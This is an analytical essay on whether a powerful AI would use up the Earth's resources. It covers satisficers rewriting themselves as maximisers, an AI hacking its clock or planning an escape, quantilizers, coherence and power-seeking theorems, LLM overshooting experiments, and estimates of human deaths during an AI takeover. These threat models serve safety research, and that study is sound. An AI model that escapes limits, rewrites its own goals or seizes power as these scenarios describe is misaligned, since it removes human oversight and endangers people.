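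Armstrong's main worry is that a satisficer able to rewrite itself might become a maximiser. Judged by the agent's own utility function, a maximiser does at least as well as a satisficer, unless others penalise it for being a maximiser. If reaching the threshold directly takes a complicated plan and rewriting itself is simple, the agent can reach the threshold more easily by rewriting itself. He concludes that satisficers are probably as dangerous as maximisers unless their programmers find a very good way to ban this kind of rewriting.

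A commenter described a case in which a satisficer can meet its target only by rewriting itself as a maximiser. Sally, a satisficer with a target of nine paperclips, goes on a game show that starts with a coin toss. If she loses, she gets eight paperclips. If she wins, she is offered nine, but gets ten if she turns them down. As a satisficer she would accept the nine, so before the toss she expects ½ × 8 + ½ × 9 = 8.5, which is below her target. As a maximiser she would turn down the nine and expect ½ × 8 + ½ × 10 = 9.

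The example shows that some satisficers have a reason to rewrite themselves, but Armstrong concludes more than that. A satisficer that already expects to pass its threshold has no need to change. Other commenters pointed out that Sally could also reach nine by choosing a whole strategy before the toss and sticking to it. The danger seems greatest when the target is hard to reach by ordinary means. A satisficer that needs ten paperclips may well buy a box, but one that has to cure a disease might find that building a maximiser is the easiest way to meet its threshold. The maximiser could then carry on long after that threshold was met.

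### Time limits

Katja Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, thinks that maximising many utility functions leads quickly to an interest in controlling everything. Her exceptions are functions that are easy to satiate or that concern only the near future. A short horizon can limit resource use because infrastructure takes time to become useful. In Armstrong and Sandberg's plan for Mercury, the first new mirrors arrive after five years, so an agent that cared only about the coming year would gain nothing by starting it.

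Ordinary discounting may be too weak to stop an agent from investing in growth. An industry that doubles every year is 8,192 times as large after 13 years. An agent that discounts at 10% a year values output at that date at about 27% of its full worth, so it still values the larger industry's output more than 2,000 times as much as the original industry's. That agent would invest, but an agent with a strict cut-off at one year would not.

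A strict cut-off depends on the agent's measure of time. Salamon imagines an AI that cares too much about the next second's reward to plan an escape that takes several seconds. She warns that if its designers tie the goal to a clock, the AI may hack the clock. With a more robust definition of time, it might put all its effort into inventing a time machine.

A deadline may not limit an agent's use of resources. If the surest way to have a million paperclips by Friday is to release machines that copy themselves, an agent that doesn't care about anything after Friday has no reason to make them stop afterward.

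### Penalties on side effects

A penalty on side effects gives the agent a reason to leave the rest of the world as it was. In its simplest form, the agent maximises

V = U − λD

where D measures how far the world has departed from what would have happened if the agent had done nothing, and λ sets the weight of the penalty. With a satiable goal, the penalty can be light. The paperclip counter can gain at most 0.001 from further checks, so a penalty of 0.002 for destroying the biosphere would stop it. With a linear goal, the penalty would have to outweigh everything the agent could make out of the planet.

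Defining D is harder. A reader of *Superintelligence 12* suggests telling the AI to make ten paperclips and then do nothing, without killing people, disturbing the world or preventing it from going on as usual. The reader argues that an AI unable to understand this could not understand "make 10 paperclips" either. That is a fair point about understanding, but the designers also have to make the instruction part of the AI's goal, because an AI can know exactly what they meant and still pursue something else.

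"As usual" also covers far more than a count of paperclips. Almost anything the agent does will eventually change the weather somewhere, so D has to ignore some changes and count others. If D counts every change, the agent can do almost nothing useful, but if D leaves out plankton, the agent has no reason to spare them. The agent might also seek certainty again, by watching and controlling the world to be sure that nothing unusual happened, though a good definition of D would count that control as a disturbance.

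Another reader proposes a limit on energy, which is easier to measure. A thousand kilowatt-hours would be more than enough to make ten paperclips but far too little to convert a planet. But the limit would have to cover the energy used by every machine the agent built and everyone it persuaded to help, and the reader doesn't explain how to count that. According to a reply on the same page, Bostrom discusses similar limits at length and still thinks it would be extremely difficult to constrain the AI.

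### Quantilizers

A quantilizer picks at random from the better actions in some ordinary range of behaviour. *New paper* (2015), an announcement by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), explains the design, which MIRI researcher Jessica Taylor presented in 2016. The designers start with a base distribution γ, such as a list of actions weighted by how likely a person is to take them. The quantilizer ranks these actions by expected utility, keeps the top fraction *q*, and picks one at random according to the original weights.

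With *q* = 0.01, a quantilizer acts like someone from the most effective 1% of people doing the job. If asked to make a million paperclips, it might count them several times, as a very careful clerk would, but it would be very unlikely to cover a continent with counting machines.

The design also limits the expected harm. Keeping only the top 1% makes each surviving action at most 100 times as likely as it was before, and removes the rest. If Q(a) is the probability that the quantilizer takes action *a*, and c(a) is the cost of that action, which is never negative, then

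Σ Q(a) × c(a) ≤ (1/q) × Σ γ(a) × c(a)

The expected harm is therefore at most 1/*q* times that of the base distribution, or 100 times when *q* is 0.01. If a person doing the job had a one-in-a-trillion chance of setting off planet conversion, the quantilizer's chance would be at most one in ten billion. This limit holds for any kind of harm, so the designers don't need to list the possible harms as they would for a side-effect penalty. A maximiser has no such limit because it always takes the top-ranked action, however rarely people would take it.

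A satisficer may build a maximiser to meet its goal. MIRI points out that a quantilizer can avoid this if building a maximiser is very unlikely under γ, its base distribution over actions. Whether it is unlikely depends on whose behaviour γ describes. Programmers often write optimising software, so a distribution based on their work might give building a maximiser a noticeable probability. MIRI accepts that the method depends strongly on the choice of γ.

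Repetition weakens the guarantee too. Suppose the base distribution carries a one-in-a-million chance of disaster each day. The quantilizer's chance could be up to 100 times higher, or one in 10,000, which over ten years comes to about 31%. Separate choices can also add up to a plan that hardly anyone would carry out. A particular sequence of three steps could be up to a million (100³) times as likely as under the base distribution. Taylor showed that ordinary quantilizers do badly in repeated games. In the newsletter discussion of *Risk-Averse AIs*, one of the paper's co-authors calls how to train a quantilizer an open problem.

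### What premise 2 needs

Satisficers and quantilizers can spare the planet even if premise 2 is true of them. More resources would still raise their expected utility, but they don't act on every gain. The response therefore works only if the agent does act on every gain, or comes close enough to doing so.

For a maximiser, premise 2 holds if the goal is unlimited, or if its limit is so high that using a whole planet would barely bring the agent closer to it. It also holds if the goal is modest but the agent keeps using resources to become more certain that it has met the goal, and has no reason to use less. A maximiser with a modest goal could therefore convert the planet, but this is easy to prevent in principle, since a penalty of one millionth was enough to stop the paperclip counter after three recounts. In practice, the designers would have to make sure that the agent cared about the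 right penalty and that none of its other goals was unlimited.

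## Whether capable agents must be maximisers

Satisficers and quantilizers don't pursue every gain, but some researchers think that any agent, including one of these, will end up behaving like a maximiser if it becomes good enough at reaching its goals.

### The coherence argument

The argument starts from a theorem that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved in the 1940s. It concerns preferences between lotteries, where a lottery is a set of possible outcomes with a probability for each. An agent's preferences match those of an expected-utility maximiser if and only if they satisfy four axioms:

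- Completeness: given any two lotteries, the agent prefers one of them or is indifferent between them.
- Transitivity: if the agent likes X at least as much as Y, and Y at least as much as Z, it likes X at least as much as Z.
- Independence: if the agent prefers X to Y, it also prefers a gamble between X and some third lottery to the same gamble with Y in place of X.
- Continuity: if the agent prefers X to Y and Y to Z, some gamble between X and Z is better than Y, and some other gamble between them is worse.

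The theorem doesn't show that real agents will satisfy the axioms, so researchers argue for that using money pumps, which are series of trades that leave an agent worse off by its own standards. *Money-Pump Arguments* (Gustafsson, 2022) begins with an agent that prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. Suppose these are a copper mine, an iron mine and a tin mine, and the agent will pay $1 to swap any mine for one it prefers. It starts with the copper mine and $100, then pays $1 each time to swap copper for tin, tin for iron, and iron for copper. It now has the copper mine again but only $97, and after 33 such rounds it will have $1.

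This simple version works on an agent that looks only one trade ahead. An agent that saw the whole series coming might refuse the first swap. Gustafsson therefore requires a case in which the agent ends up paying for something it could have kept for free, even though it knew in advance what decisions it would face.

Thornley (2023), in *There are no coherence theorems*, describes an argument made by people in AI safety. They claim that an agent that doesn't maximise expected utility is liable to choose a dominated strategy, meaning one that is worse than an alternative in some way the agent cares about and better in no way. They also claim that sufficiently advanced agents won't choose dominated strategies, and conclude that such agents will look like expected-utility maximisers.

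The argument doesn't require an agent to be perfectly consistent. In *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities*, Yudkowsky accepts that a machine intelligence might still go in circles where avoiding them was too hard to compute. But people would be even less able to spot those circles, so it may make sense for them to treat the machine as having consistent preferences.

Even if the argument succeeds, it leaves open how much the agent wants. An agent that has a goal it can fully satisfy and needs few resources to run can obey all four axioms and stop after using a few tonnes of steel. An agent that most wants a planet covered in forest can obey them too. Coherence would therefore help the standard response only by ruling out an agent that sees an overall gain and doesn't act on it.

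### Gaps in an agent's preferences

Thornley objects that none of the theorems people cite supports the claim about dominated strategies. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem isn't about losses. Dutch book arguments are about bets that guarantee a loss, but they constrain an agent's beliefs, not its preferences. The complete class theorem links avoiding dominated strategies to maximising expected utility, but only for agents whose preferences are already complete and transitive.

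Thornley thinks completeness is the weak point. Suppose someone has to choose between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album, and prefers neither. If they were indifferent, adding a dollar to the egg would settle the choice. If it doesn't, and it may well not, they have what he calls a preferential gap. An agent with such gaps can't be an expected-utility maximiser, because a utility function would have to assign the egg and the album equal numbers, and then the extra dollar would settle the choice.

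In a money pump, this agent would start with the egg and a dollar. It doesn't prefer them to the album, so it may trade them for the album. It doesn't prefer the album to the egg alone, so it may then trade the album for the egg, losing a dollar for nothing. But its preferences don't force it to make both trades. Thornley suggests a policy of never choosing anything worse than an option the agent has already turned down, so after giving up the egg and the dollar, it would refuse the egg alone. He shows that an agent with transitive strict preferences that can foresee its choices can always follow this policy without acting against its preferences, and that the policy protects it from every money pump of this type. Gustafsson's arguments for the other three axioms all assume completeness, so they don't apply to this agent.

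An agent could have a preferential gap between a living Earth and an Earth covered in factories, preferring neither, and offering it a few more factories might not change that. It could then leave the planet alone for ever or convert it without making a mistake either way. Incomplete preferences therefore don't protect the planet, even though they mean the agent doesn't have to convert it.

A commenter on Thornley's post defends the older claim, pointing out that every theorem has assumptions and a summary in plain English can't list them all. The commenter offers a short theorem: if an agent puts a price on every swap between possible worlds, and no series of swaps can drain money from it, then its preferences aren't circular. Thornley accepts the theorem but replies that it rules out only circular preferences, which an agent can avoid without maximising expected utility. They end up agreeing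 about the mathematics and disagreeing mainly about whether earlier writers had made an error. The commenter also notes that a money pump may be harmless if nobody is around to run it.

### A utility function for any behaviour

Another objection is that calling something a maximiser may not rule out any behaviour. Any agent, or even a rock, perfectly maximises a utility function that gives 1 to the exact history of everything it ever does and 0 to every other history.

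Gallow (2024) proves in *Instrumental Divergence* that if the description of an outcome includes the act that led to it, every act available to an agent is its best choice under infinitely many sets of desires. Even the owner of the three mines may have made no mistake. If it enjoys swapping mines, it paid $99 for 99 enjoyable swaps. It lost out only if we assume that it cares about mines and money and not about the trading itself.

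Defenders can reply by restricting the kind of utility function. A function that depends only on the number of paperclips in the world rules out some behaviour, since an agent with that function would never melt paperclips for no reason. But coherence alone gives no reason to expect such goals. The commenter who defended the theorems accepts this, and says that anyone arguing for AI risk also has to argue that an AI will be goal-directed. The commenter thinks there are plausible arguments for that which don't depend on coherence. One is that people will pay for systems that can work out how to reach a given objective.

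### Degrees of goal-directedness

Grace doubts that the goal-directedness people will pay for is the dangerous kind. Exact utility maximisation is too hard to compute, so every physical system with goals is at best what she calls a pseudo-agent, which pushes towards some outcome without taking every opportunity to bring it about. She imagines a range of pseudo-agents that begins with an ordinary thermostat. A more goal-directed thermostat might also control the windows, and one near the far end might fund research, influence the local culture and build a mining empire, all to keep a room at 68 degrees Fahrenheit.

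A system near the beginning of the range can still be useful. Grace describes a house-tidying robot that follows a huge number of rules like "if the body is in the hallway, move north". It would reliably tidy the house, but it wouldn't look for strange new ways to do so, and it wouldn't tend to make itself more coherent unless one of its rules happened to lead there. Similarly, an AI that behaved like someone trying to make Walmart profitable would forecast sales and plan strategy without considering whether the end of the biosphere might benefit Walmart.

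She thinks buyers may prefer such systems. If maximisers cause terrible damage whenever their goals are slightly wrong, they will also cause smaller damage that their owners notice, and the owners will want something less single-minded. She adds that employers often prefer staff who predictably follow rules to staff who pursue the company's success in unforeseen ways. Because other people bear some of the harm, she expects buyers to choose more agency than is good for society, but less than the maximum.

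Grace accepts that coherence arguments identify a pressure on agents to change themselves, but says that nobody has measured how strong it is. The changes also may not make their preferences coherent. She imagines an agent that prefers apples to bananas, likes bananas and oranges equally, prefers oranges to pears, and prefers pears to apples. It notices a problem with oranges and responds by valuing them the same as pears, but its preferences still run in a circle.

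In her 2022 essay, she pictured a world in which most demand was for systems that transform inputs without pursuing any goal. Companies have since moved towards agents that call tools and make long sequences of decisions. That weakens her suggestion that goal-directed systems might stay rare. It weakens her argument about degrees less, because an agent can work through a long task without searching for every possible way to do it better.

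Grace also questions whether taking over the universe is worthwhile for many goals. She gives the example of wanting some good romance. She agrees that owning the universe would help if it took no effort, but finds the idea laughable because it would take enormous resources and be extremely difficult. She grants that a takeover would probably be easier for an AI, but asks whether it would be so much easier that it went from absurd to obviously the best move.

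This is a strong objection to predicting that an AI will try to take over. It is weaker against the conditional claim, because premise 5 gives the agent enough power and time that it has almost nothing to lose by taking over. Against that claim, only her doubt that capable agents must be maximisers remains. Even with nothing to lose, a pseudo-agent might not take the planet if nothing in its make-up led it to consider doing so.

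Finally, Grace applies the argument to corporations. They pursue goals that differ from society's, seek power, and can do things no individual could, yet people don't generally expect them to end the world. Defenders of the argument can answer that corporations consist of people, or are too incoherent or not intelligent enough. Grace replies that the argument about AI must then rely explicitly on those differences, since corporations also have goals and seek power.

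### What an agent with random goals would do

Several researchers have tried to prove how a rational agent would behave when nothing is known about its goals. They all assume that the agent maximises expected utility, so their results can't show whether capable agents do.

In 2021, Alexander Turner and colleagues concluded from a study of Markov decision processes that most goals favour actions that keep more options open. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Tarsney, 2025) describes this setting as one in which an agent moves forever through a finite set of states, each with a reward, and maximises the total, with later rewards discounted. To make sense of "most goals", Turner and colleagues assumed a symmetry, so that swapping the rewards of two states gives an equally likely goal.

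For example, suppose an agent can either shut down, which leads to one outcome, or stay on and choose later among nine others. If every ranking of the ten outcomes is equally likely, there is a 90% chance that the agent's favourite is among the nine, so it will probably stay on.

Converting the planet closes options, since an agent that fells the last rainforest can no longer have a world with rainforests. The example therefore gives an agent reason to gain control of the planet, but not to convert it while still undecided. Once the agent acts on its goal, the same symmetry makes a living biosphere an unlikely outcome. If the Earth's surface could be arranged in a million ways and a thousand of them included a living biosphere, a random agent's favourite would be one of the thousand only 0.1% of the time. But that figure depends entirely on how one counts arrangements and on the assumption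 that real AIs' goals resemble random draws.

Gallow's results are less favourable to instrumental convergence. He represents an agent's desires by giving each possible world a random number for how desirable it is. He assumes that every number has the same expected value, is as likely to fall a given distance above that value as below it, and is independent of the others. In a one-off choice between two acts, the agent is then equally likely to prefer either, whatever the acts are.

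With three or more acts, a slight bias appears. If the numbers follow normal distributions with standard deviation σ, the standard deviation of an act's expected utility is

σ × √(Σ P(W)²)

where P(W) is the probability that the act leads to world W. An act with one certain result has a standard deviation of σ, and one that spreads its probability evenly over four worlds has half that. A wider spread gives an act a better chance of coming out on top, and also of coming last. Suppose the agent chooses between one certain act and two acts that each lead to four other worlds with equal probability. It chooses the certain act about 40% of the time and each of the others about 30% of the time.

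This bias could make an agent either less or more likely to convert the planet. Fighting humanity for the planet leaves a great deal to chance, so the bias counts slightly against doing so. But an agent that has already won may find a field of solar panels easier to predict than a jungle, which would favour conversion. Either way, the bias is far from enough to make conversion the expected result.

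Gallow also considers sequences of choices, and finds biases towards preserving one's desires and towards acts that allow more choices later. *A timing problem for instrumental convergence* disputes the first bias, arguing that a rational agent need not tend to preserve its goals. About the second bias, Gallow told critics of a draft that more of the agent's possible plans begin with an act that opens up choices, but such acts also leave more to chance. He didn't know which effect would be stronger in a given case. He finds no bias towards acquiring resources or survival, and concludes that the biases he does find at best weakly support Bostrom's expectation of catastrophe.

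Gallow's assumptions partly explain these results. In a one-off choice, the agent has no later choices in which to use resources. Treating how much the agent likes each world as independent of how much it likes the others also removes most of what makes resources useful. An agent that likes a world with a million paperclips will probably like one with a million and one, which is why steel is useful to it in so many situations. Gallow responds to such complaints by asking which distribution of desires his critics would use instead.

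Tarsney uses a more general model, a decision tree that ends in one of at least three outcomes. His random agent has no built-in bias towards any outcome, could have almost any utility function, and isn't indifferent to everything. He measures its power by the range of lotteries it can bring about. If one branch of the tree offers every lottery that another offers and at least one more, the agent is more likely to choose the first branch. If the extra lotteries extend its choice in every direction, so that it can do slightly better whatever it wants, it chooses that branch with probability 1. It would even accept some small risk of a bad outcome to reach that branch. Tarsney suggests that money, energy and computing power could increase an agent's power in this way, though he admits that this idealises them.

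Real options are rarely so easy to rank. Tarsney proves that no complete ranking of situations by power could predict a random agent's choices in general. Suppose there are four outcomes, and an agent can either rule out one of its choice, leaving the other three equally likely, or raise the probability of one to 1/2, leaving the others at 1/6 each. An agent that assigns one outcome a utility of 0 and the rest 1 has an expected utility of 1 under the first option and 5/6 under the second. An agent that assigns one outcome a utility of 1 and the rest 0 has an expected utility of 1/3 under the first and 1/2 under the second. Neither option gives more power overall, because the first agent needs the power to prevent an outcome and the second needs the power to bring one about.

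An agent that is content with most futures may want only enough power to prevent a few bad ones, and a bunker and a power station might be enough for that. It would want to control far more of the planet if it found nearly every future worthless.

The exception is absolute power, the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. No expected-utility maximiser would prefer any other situation, and near-absolute power is nearly as attractive. Tarsney therefore thinks instrumental convergence predicts more about AIs with a good chance of near-absolute power, and relatively little about AIs in a world of many competing powers, where trying to seize power is dangerous and rules out other things they might want.

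He leaves open how often a random agent would gamble on a poor chance of success, but a crude calculation shows how much the odds matter. It assigns near-absolute power a utility of 1 and a failed attempt a utility of 0, and assumes that the utility of the agent's present situation is equally likely to be anything in between. The agent makes the attempt if its chance of success, *p*, is greater than the utility of its present situation, so the probability that it tries is also *p*. If the chance of success is 1%, then 1% of random agents try, and if it is 99%, then 99% do.

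The formal results are therefore strongest in the situation the response describes, where the agent has the power and the time. Even there, they are about gaining power, not what the agent then does with it. An agent with absolute power over the Earth could keep every forest standing, and whether it would depends on its goal.

Sharadin's *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* raises a more basic difficulty. The claim that resources would promote almost any goal depends on what it means to promote a goal, and philosophers disagree about that. Some accounts appeal to probability and others to fit. On a simple probabilistic account, an act promotes a goal if it makes success more likely. Dismantling a mountain to build one more paperclip detector would then promote the goal of having a million paperclips, even if it raised the chance of success by only a trillionth. Almost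 everything an agent might do promotes a goal in this weak sense, so showing that an act promotes a goal doesn't show that it would be worth the effort.

### Tests with a quantity to keep in balance

Experiments can show whether current systems overshoot when a task calls for moderation. In *BioBlue*, Pihlakas and Kuriakose (2025) had two language models, Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini, manage simple quantities, much as a body regulates its temperature. Each model completed ten runs of 100 steps on each task. At every step, the model received the rules, the full history and its latest rewards, and returned one or two whole numbers.

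In the simplest balancing task, each model had to keep one level close to a target of 100 while random changes pushed it up or down. The model could add to the level or do nothing. Each unit it added earned one point, but when the level was more than ten units from the target, the model lost ten points for every unit of the gap. Both models mostly succeeded.

They did much worse when they had two levels to maintain. In one run, GPT-4o mini kept both near the target for about 40 steps, then began raising the second, which finished 227 units above the target. In another run, it added 15 units, then 20, then 25, and kept increasing the amount by five, with a few interruptions, until it was adding 325. At that point it earned 325 points for the units it added and lost more than 100,000 for being nearly 11,000 units too high.

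Another task had two stocks with diminishing returns, a limit of ten units a step, and a penalty for imbalance. Claude 3.5 Haiku began one run sensibly, then from step 11 put everything into the first stock, which ended at 1,076 while the second stayed at 154. By the reward formula, its last ten units earned about 0.9 points but would have earned about 6.3 in the second stock, and by then the penalty had reached 460 points a step. When the experimenters explicitly told the models to balance the stocks, the models did better but still sometimes failed.

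A maximiser would have avoided these failures because they lost the models reward, even though they look like runaway maximisation. Pihlakas and Kuriakose offer several possible explanations, including that the models default to maximising when uncertain or that they continue the pattern of their own recent answers. Additions that rise by five each time look a lot like a continued number sequence. In a fourth task, where the models harvested a resource that grew back, Claude 3.5 Haiku took too much, but GPT-4o mini took too little and often repeated the same few numbers. Copying earlier answers would also explain GPT-4o mini's behaviour, which a drive to maximise would not.

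Pihlakas and Kuriakose searched the logs by hand for recurring patterns and did not report overall failure rates. *Notable runaway-optimiser-like LLM failure modes*, a post about the project, explains that individual runs seemed much more interesting than averages. They call failures rare in the task with one level and systematic in the task with two levels, though some runs succeeded throughout. *Black box interpretability methodology blueprint*, a plan for follow-up research, says that models "occasionally" flip into pursuing a single objective without limit. The two models date from 2024 and were small even then, so the far more capable systems that followed may not make the same mistakes.

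*SimulCost* (2026) found a related problem in a more realistic job, where language models had to choose settings for physics simulations and every attempt used computing time. Some reached an adequate result early and kept searching for the best one, although their instructions said that every attempt added to the computing time used. Some chose far finer settings than the problem needed. Others stopped too early, at the first result that seemed to work. Experts who read the models' reasoning concluded that the models were poor at judging when a result was good enough.

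The tests give little support to the idea that capable systems turn into maximisers, since the failures look more like incompetence than maximising. But the tests do suggest that a designer can't make a system moderate just by describing a moderate goal to it.

### From more resources to all of them

Bostrom argues that because resources would be useful for a wide range of goals, many agents are likely to pursue them. Thorstad, in *What power seeking theorems do not show*, separates these two claims, and Gallow explains why the second doesn't follow from the first. Being a billionaire might help Gallow achieve his ends, but he isn't likely to try to become one, because he values the time it would take more than the money. Similarly, an AI that wanted only to deliver a quart of milk as soon as possible would have no reason to hoard resources first, since that would delay the delivery.

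People often answer that a superintelligence would find resources much easier to get. Gallow objects that this assumes something about the agent's desires, because a drawback is something the agent wants to avoid. He is right that intelligence can't make an agent stop minding a loss, but it can reduce the time and energy a project takes, and most agents with something else to do want to save both.

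*Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) adds that agents usually have several goals and won't always sacrifice all the others for one. One would have to show not only that power would be useful to an AI, but also that the AI cares so little about the consequences that it would accept the complete disempowerment of humanity to get it.

How much an agent has already taken is a poor guide to where it will stop. If an AI buys ten data centres, we can infer that the tenth was worth its price to the AI. The thousandth will be worth buying too if the AI's goal is linear in resources and prices stay the same, but if the goal is satiable, even the eleventh may not be. To predict whether the AI would go on to take the last forest, an observer would need to know how quickly the value of further resources falls and what else the AI would have to give up.

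Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne similarly argue that a country that seeks power doesn't necessarily destroy all its competitors, since it may also place at least a modest value on the welfare of their people.

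## How much care or trade would spare the planet

An agent that places only a modest value on other beings may still protect them if it gives up little by doing so. So the more the agent would have to give up to leave the Earth alone, the more wrong premise 1 (no intrinsic care) or premise 4 (no restraint) would have to be for the Earth to survive.

### The threshold

Suppose an agent's utility rises in proportion to the share of its resources that it spends on its main goal. It also gives a small weight, *w*, to the Earth's survival, which leaves a weight of 1 − *w* for the main goal. If sparing the Earth costs a share *c* of the agent's resources, its two choices are worth

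U(spare) = (1 − w)(1 − c) + w

U(take) = 1 − w

The agent spares the Earth if w > (1 − w)c. When *w* and *c* are both small, this is almost exactly

w > c

An agent that encloses the Sun might give up about 10⁻⁹ of its energy by leaving a carefully designed gap in the collectors, or 10⁻⁴ with a less careful one. An agent that gives sparing the planet a weight of one millionth would accept the first loss even if it were several hundred times larger, but the second is a hundred times more than it would accept. In a comment under *But why would the AI kill us?*, Christiano puts a trillionth of humanity's resources at $100 a year. On that scale, 10⁻⁹ is $100,000 a year, which one rich person could pay, and 10⁻⁴ is $10 billion a year.

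Besides giving up some sunlight, an AI that spared the planet would expand more slowly. Greenblatt estimates the delay and the resources lost to it in *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (2025), which he calls low-effort notes on a very speculative topic. He guesses that keeping people alive would delay an AI's industrial expansion by less than a month, and that the AI would lose well under a billionth of the resources it could eventually reach. He thinks leaving the Earth itself intact, by doing more of the building in space, would probably take less than an extra year and lose the AI something like a billionth of those resources.

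Those figures assume a patient agent. One that discounts the future at 10% a year loses about 9.5% of the value of its prospects by waiting a year, so it would spare the Earth only if the Earth made up nearly a tenth of what it cares about. Greenblatt adds that an agent this impatient would have less reason to attempt a takeover and more reason to accept a deal.

Even a patient agent can lose far more from danger than from delay. If leaving people alive raises the agent's chance of losing everything by 0.1%, the expected loss is 10⁻³ of the total, a million times the loss from the careful gap. Soares argues that there would be some danger because people who have built one superintelligence might build another. He thinks that taking people apart would be easier than watching them closely enough to prevent this.

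Carl Shulman, Salamon's co-author on risk-averse AI, disputed this in the same discussion. He argued that an AI society could assign several superintelligent police to every human, and that the police would use few resources compared with the food and energy people need. Christiano agrees that a very powerful AI could make itself safe from humanity using less than a trillionth of its resources, but he finds it plausible that a weak AI would kill most people to win. An agent is therefore likely to give up the most by sparing people during the takeover, and less once it has the unopposed power assumed in premise 5.

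### Separate prices for people and forests

Forests pose almost none of this danger. An agent that puts a weight of one millionth on all life might kill everyone during the takeover, when sparing them would mean giving up 10⁻³ of what it otherwise values, and then leave the forests standing because that would mean giving up only 10⁻⁹. Its weapons could still damage the forests.

An AI could also save humans without saving nature. By Greenblatt's estimates, keeping people alive in shelters would take fewer resources than preserving the Earth, and scanning their brains to run them as software would take fewer still, perhaps a trillionth of the AI's total. An agent that gave humans a weight of 10⁻¹¹ and nature none might therefore scan people's brains and allow the forests to be destroyed.

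A commenter under Greenblatt's notes described an AI that cares about whales and chimpanzees as much as about people. The commenter argued that saving them all would take many more resources, because the AI would have to separate them from the ecosystems they depend on. Leaving the whole planet alone might then take the fewest resources, so wider care would require more from the AI but also protect far more.

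### A share of wealth or a fixed amount

In the threshold model, *w* is a share of everything the agent values. But an agent might value the Earth at a fixed amount, in which case *w* would shrink as the agent's opportunities grew.

A reader's reply on Redwood Research's site describes a hypothetical AI that loses 1 unit of utility for each living human it kills, gains 1,000 units from each star it uses itself, and gains 10 from each star it gives to humans. Killing eight billion people would be as bad for it as losing eight million stars. It would give up the solar system to avoid killing everyone, but it would never give the survivors a star for their own use. If the delay needed to save them meant losing a galaxy of 100 billion stars, even one of a billion galaxies within reach, the AI would let everyone die, because that galaxy is worth more than 10,000 times as much to it as their lives.

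Another commenter under Greenblatt's notes makes this objection in general terms. An AI whose utility is linear in resources will compare a whole galaxy directly with the Earth, even if that galaxy is only one in a billion. The commenter thinks that caring about fractions rather than absolute amounts is a human habit that a superintelligence would be unlikely to share.

Greenblatt replied that by slight care he meant being willing to spend a billionth of one's resources on something, even after learning that one is extremely rich. He pointed out that even fairly utilitarian people probably wouldn't kill everyone on Earth, or wipe out a planet of aliens, to gain one more galaxy. That is a good reason to think that minds can care in this way, but weaker evidence that an AI would. The threshold argument also requires more than an AI that would prefer people to live if everything else were equal.

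Greenblatt also concedes that an agent may never act on its tiny priorities. People and organisations are bad at pursuing aims that are very minor, take very few resources and are unrelated to their other work. The agent might also have to decide to spare the Earth over and over. If it has a 0.1% chance of changing its mind at each of 10,000 decisions, the Earth has less than a 0.005% chance of surviving them all. A less consistent agent might have this problem, though a perfectly consistent maximiser wouldn't.

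### Christiano's case for slight care

Christiano argued for slight care in comments on another post by Soares, *Cosmopolitan values don't come free*. *What are the best arguments for/against AIs being "slightly 'nice'"?*, a 2024 LessWrong post, collects those comments and the replies. He defines kindness as caring about what existing weak agents want, and measures it by the share of its resources a mind would spend helping them. He thinks humans would spend much more than a millionth. Soares and Yudkowsky seem to him about 90% confident that an AI would spend less than a trillionth, and he finds it odd to be so sure that AIs will be a million times less kind than the only intelligent species anyone has observed.

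He also argues that minds are messy, and that the more separate preferences a mind has, the more likely it is that at least one of them is kind. If each preference has a 0.1% chance of favouring the protection of weaker beings, a mind with 1,000 independent preferences has a 63% chance of being slightly kind. Training is unlikely to remove such a preference, since giving up a trillionth of its resources hardly puts a mind at a disadvantage.

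According to Christiano's summary, Yudkowsky answers that human kindness depends on many accidents of human history, such as people needing to trade favours, living among allies, and using empathy to predict each other. Christiano replies that a long list of separate causes makes human kindness look less like a fluke, because other minds would have their own lists. AIs, for example, learn to imitate people who are kind, and their makers reward them for being kind to humans, or at least for appearing so. He accepts, however, that evolution shaped humans mostly before they were clever, whereas developers keep training an AI as it becomes clever, and that enough training on tasks where kindness is a serious handicap would eventually remove it.

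The argument from messiness works equally well for preferences that would harm the Earth. An AI with 1,000 odd preferences might want to turn the Earth in particular into a data centre, or to "improve" its ecosystems until nothing wild was left. Christiano mentions the data centre himself, and says that tiny preferences in either direction would matter more than the resources gained by killing people. His argument is therefore a strong objection to assuming that an AI would be exactly indifferent, but it doesn't show that the AI's preferences would be friendly. Greenblatt thinks an AI is unlikely to actively want to kill humans, and puts the chance of extinction from this cause after a takeover at 4%.

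### Soares's replies

Soares first answered that his post explains why an AI would kill people if it did not care about them at all, and he added a line at the top to make this assumption clear. He didn't want to argue there about whether a real AI would care slightly, which he considered a separate question, although he thinks making an AI care even a tiny bit is almost as hard as solving the whole alignment problem.

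Shulman still objected that most people care much more about whether they and their families will be killed than about who controls distant galaxies. If an AI takeover would probably not kill everyone, he argued, then it is misleading to tell people that it would, just as it would be wrong for climate activists to claim that missing an emissions target will soon kill everyone. He also noted that even an indifferent AI might keep people alive for trade or science, or because it didn't know how other powerful beings would react to their deaths. Soares said he was misleading no one, because he does expect people to die.

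The stipulation is legitimate in a defence of the conditional claim, but it leaves premise 1 unsupported.

Soares also doubts that an AI that cared slightly would care about the right thing. He thinks it moderately likely that an AI would care a little about something rather like humans, but he expects it to build an optimised substitute for them. He suggests that people who set out to preserve the environment might change it deeply to end the suffering of wild animals or to suit their own tastes. If he could satisfy all the preferences of every fish for $5, he might do it, but he would rather spend the money on helping the fish grow into creatures that understood friendship. An agent may therefore not spend even a trillionth of its budget on satisfying a preference if a slightly different use of the money looks better to it.

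Christiano replied that people who want to help normally ask first, and that most would try something else if the creatures hated the proposed help. He added that respecting someone's wishes usually includes leaving them some control over their own lives. In response, Soares became somewhat more inclined to think that an AI would keep existing humans and warp them in some direction it preferred, an outcome he had previously considered less likely than the AI killing them.

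Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, suggested that an AI might start out kind but, on reflection, abandon concepts such as "existing", "weak" and "preference". People who stopped believing in gods similarly stopped making sacrifices to them without feeling that they had given up any of their values. The AI might then conclude that minds that could exist deserve as much consideration as those already alive. Greenblatt objected that, by the same reasoning, humans who thought for long enough would replace existing people who wanted to live, which he finds implausible.

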